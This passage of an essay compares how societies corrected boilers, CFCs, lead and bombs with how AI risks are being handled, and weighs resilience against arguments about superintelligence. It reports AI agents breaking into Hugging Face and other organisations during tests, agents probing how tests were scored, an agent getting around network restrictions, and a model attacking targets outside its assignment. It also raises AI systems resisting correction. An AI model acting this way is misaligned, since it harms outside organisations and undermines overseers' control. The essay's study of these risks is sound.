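These cases suggest that correction is likely when the first failures are small enough to survive, people can find out what caused them, there is time to respond before something much worse happens, and someone has the power to impose rules. CFCs met all four conditions. Boilers met the first from the beginning but took decades to meet the others. With lead, the industry obscured the cause for forty years. With carbon dioxide, nobody has been able to impose sufficient rules on every large economy.

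### The AI incidents of 2026

AI has had some small early failures. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. The harm was limited, and both companies could study what had gone wrong.

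Investigators could partly establish the causes of the attack. METR examined the agents' messages and reasoning, and concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. A burst boiler never left such a detailed record. But OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Explaining one attack is also easier than explaining why training produces agents that behave this way. Similarly, steamboat crews had long known that boilers tended to explode when the water was low, without knowing why.

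OpenAI and Anthropic responded within weeks, far faster than boiler makers did. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. But in September one of OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions during training. OpenAI then announced a broader pause for its most capable models and, according to Reuters, shelved a planned release. A voluntary pause gives a company time to correct problems, but its competitors don't have to stop, and it decides for itself when to resume.

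It is unclear whether there will be enough time to correct the dangers of advanced AI. In September the British government's AI Security Institute reported on simulations in which it had switched off some safeguards on an early version of OpenAI's newest model. The model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model. Accident rates on steamboats fell, whereas this rate rose, although the simulations don't measure how often accidents happen in real use.

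Governments have the power to impose rules but have used it unevenly. In July the European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028. A New York law on the most advanced models takes effect in January 2027. At the end of September, six American technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, and in that respect weaker than even the steamboat law of 1838. OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules, much as western steamboat owners eventually asked for a better inspection system, so industry resistance may be weaker than it was in 1914.

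### Resilience and failures that allow no second attempt

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage and recover when something unexpected goes wrong. Their proposals include incident reporting, whistleblower protection, better cybersecurity and more officials who understand AI. They prefer this to restricting who may have powerful models, because such restrictions fail if one capable developer refuses to cooperate, and they can leave society dependent on a few companies. Szilard's failure to persuade Joliot-Curie to withhold fission results supports the first objection.

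In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel suggested that resilience would help because, if AI improves gradually and people use it widely, they should see minor versions of any fundamental safety problem before disastrous ones. He acknowledged that seeing a problem coming is not enough to solve it, as climate change shows.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers could not learn this way with superintelligence. They argue that developers can study mistakes only while AI is too weak to kill everyone, and that their solution must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough to do so. They compare this with a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on Earth but cannot bring back for repair.

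In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody could test this safely, so his colleagues relied on calculation and correctly concluded that it would not happen. But in 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, and the actual force was 15 million tonnes because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord treats the two calculations as a warning about relying on theory alone when a mistake could be fatal.

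A first attempt can therefore succeed, but the physicists had a much better theory of bombs than anyone has of AI. This difference supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that developers should not count on getting superintelligence right the first time. It does not show that developers would be certain to fail, or that AI will reach a point where a single failure cannot be corrected.

Resilience is the better guide for harms that leave people able to respond, such as most cyberattacks. For the worst case, people disagree about whether failures in weaker systems show how stronger ones will fail. The Franklin Institute could learn about steamboats by blowing up boilers in a quarry, because iron fails under pressure the same way there as on a boat. Researchers have not shown that an AI system will behave the same way during testing as when it is powerful enough to resist correction.
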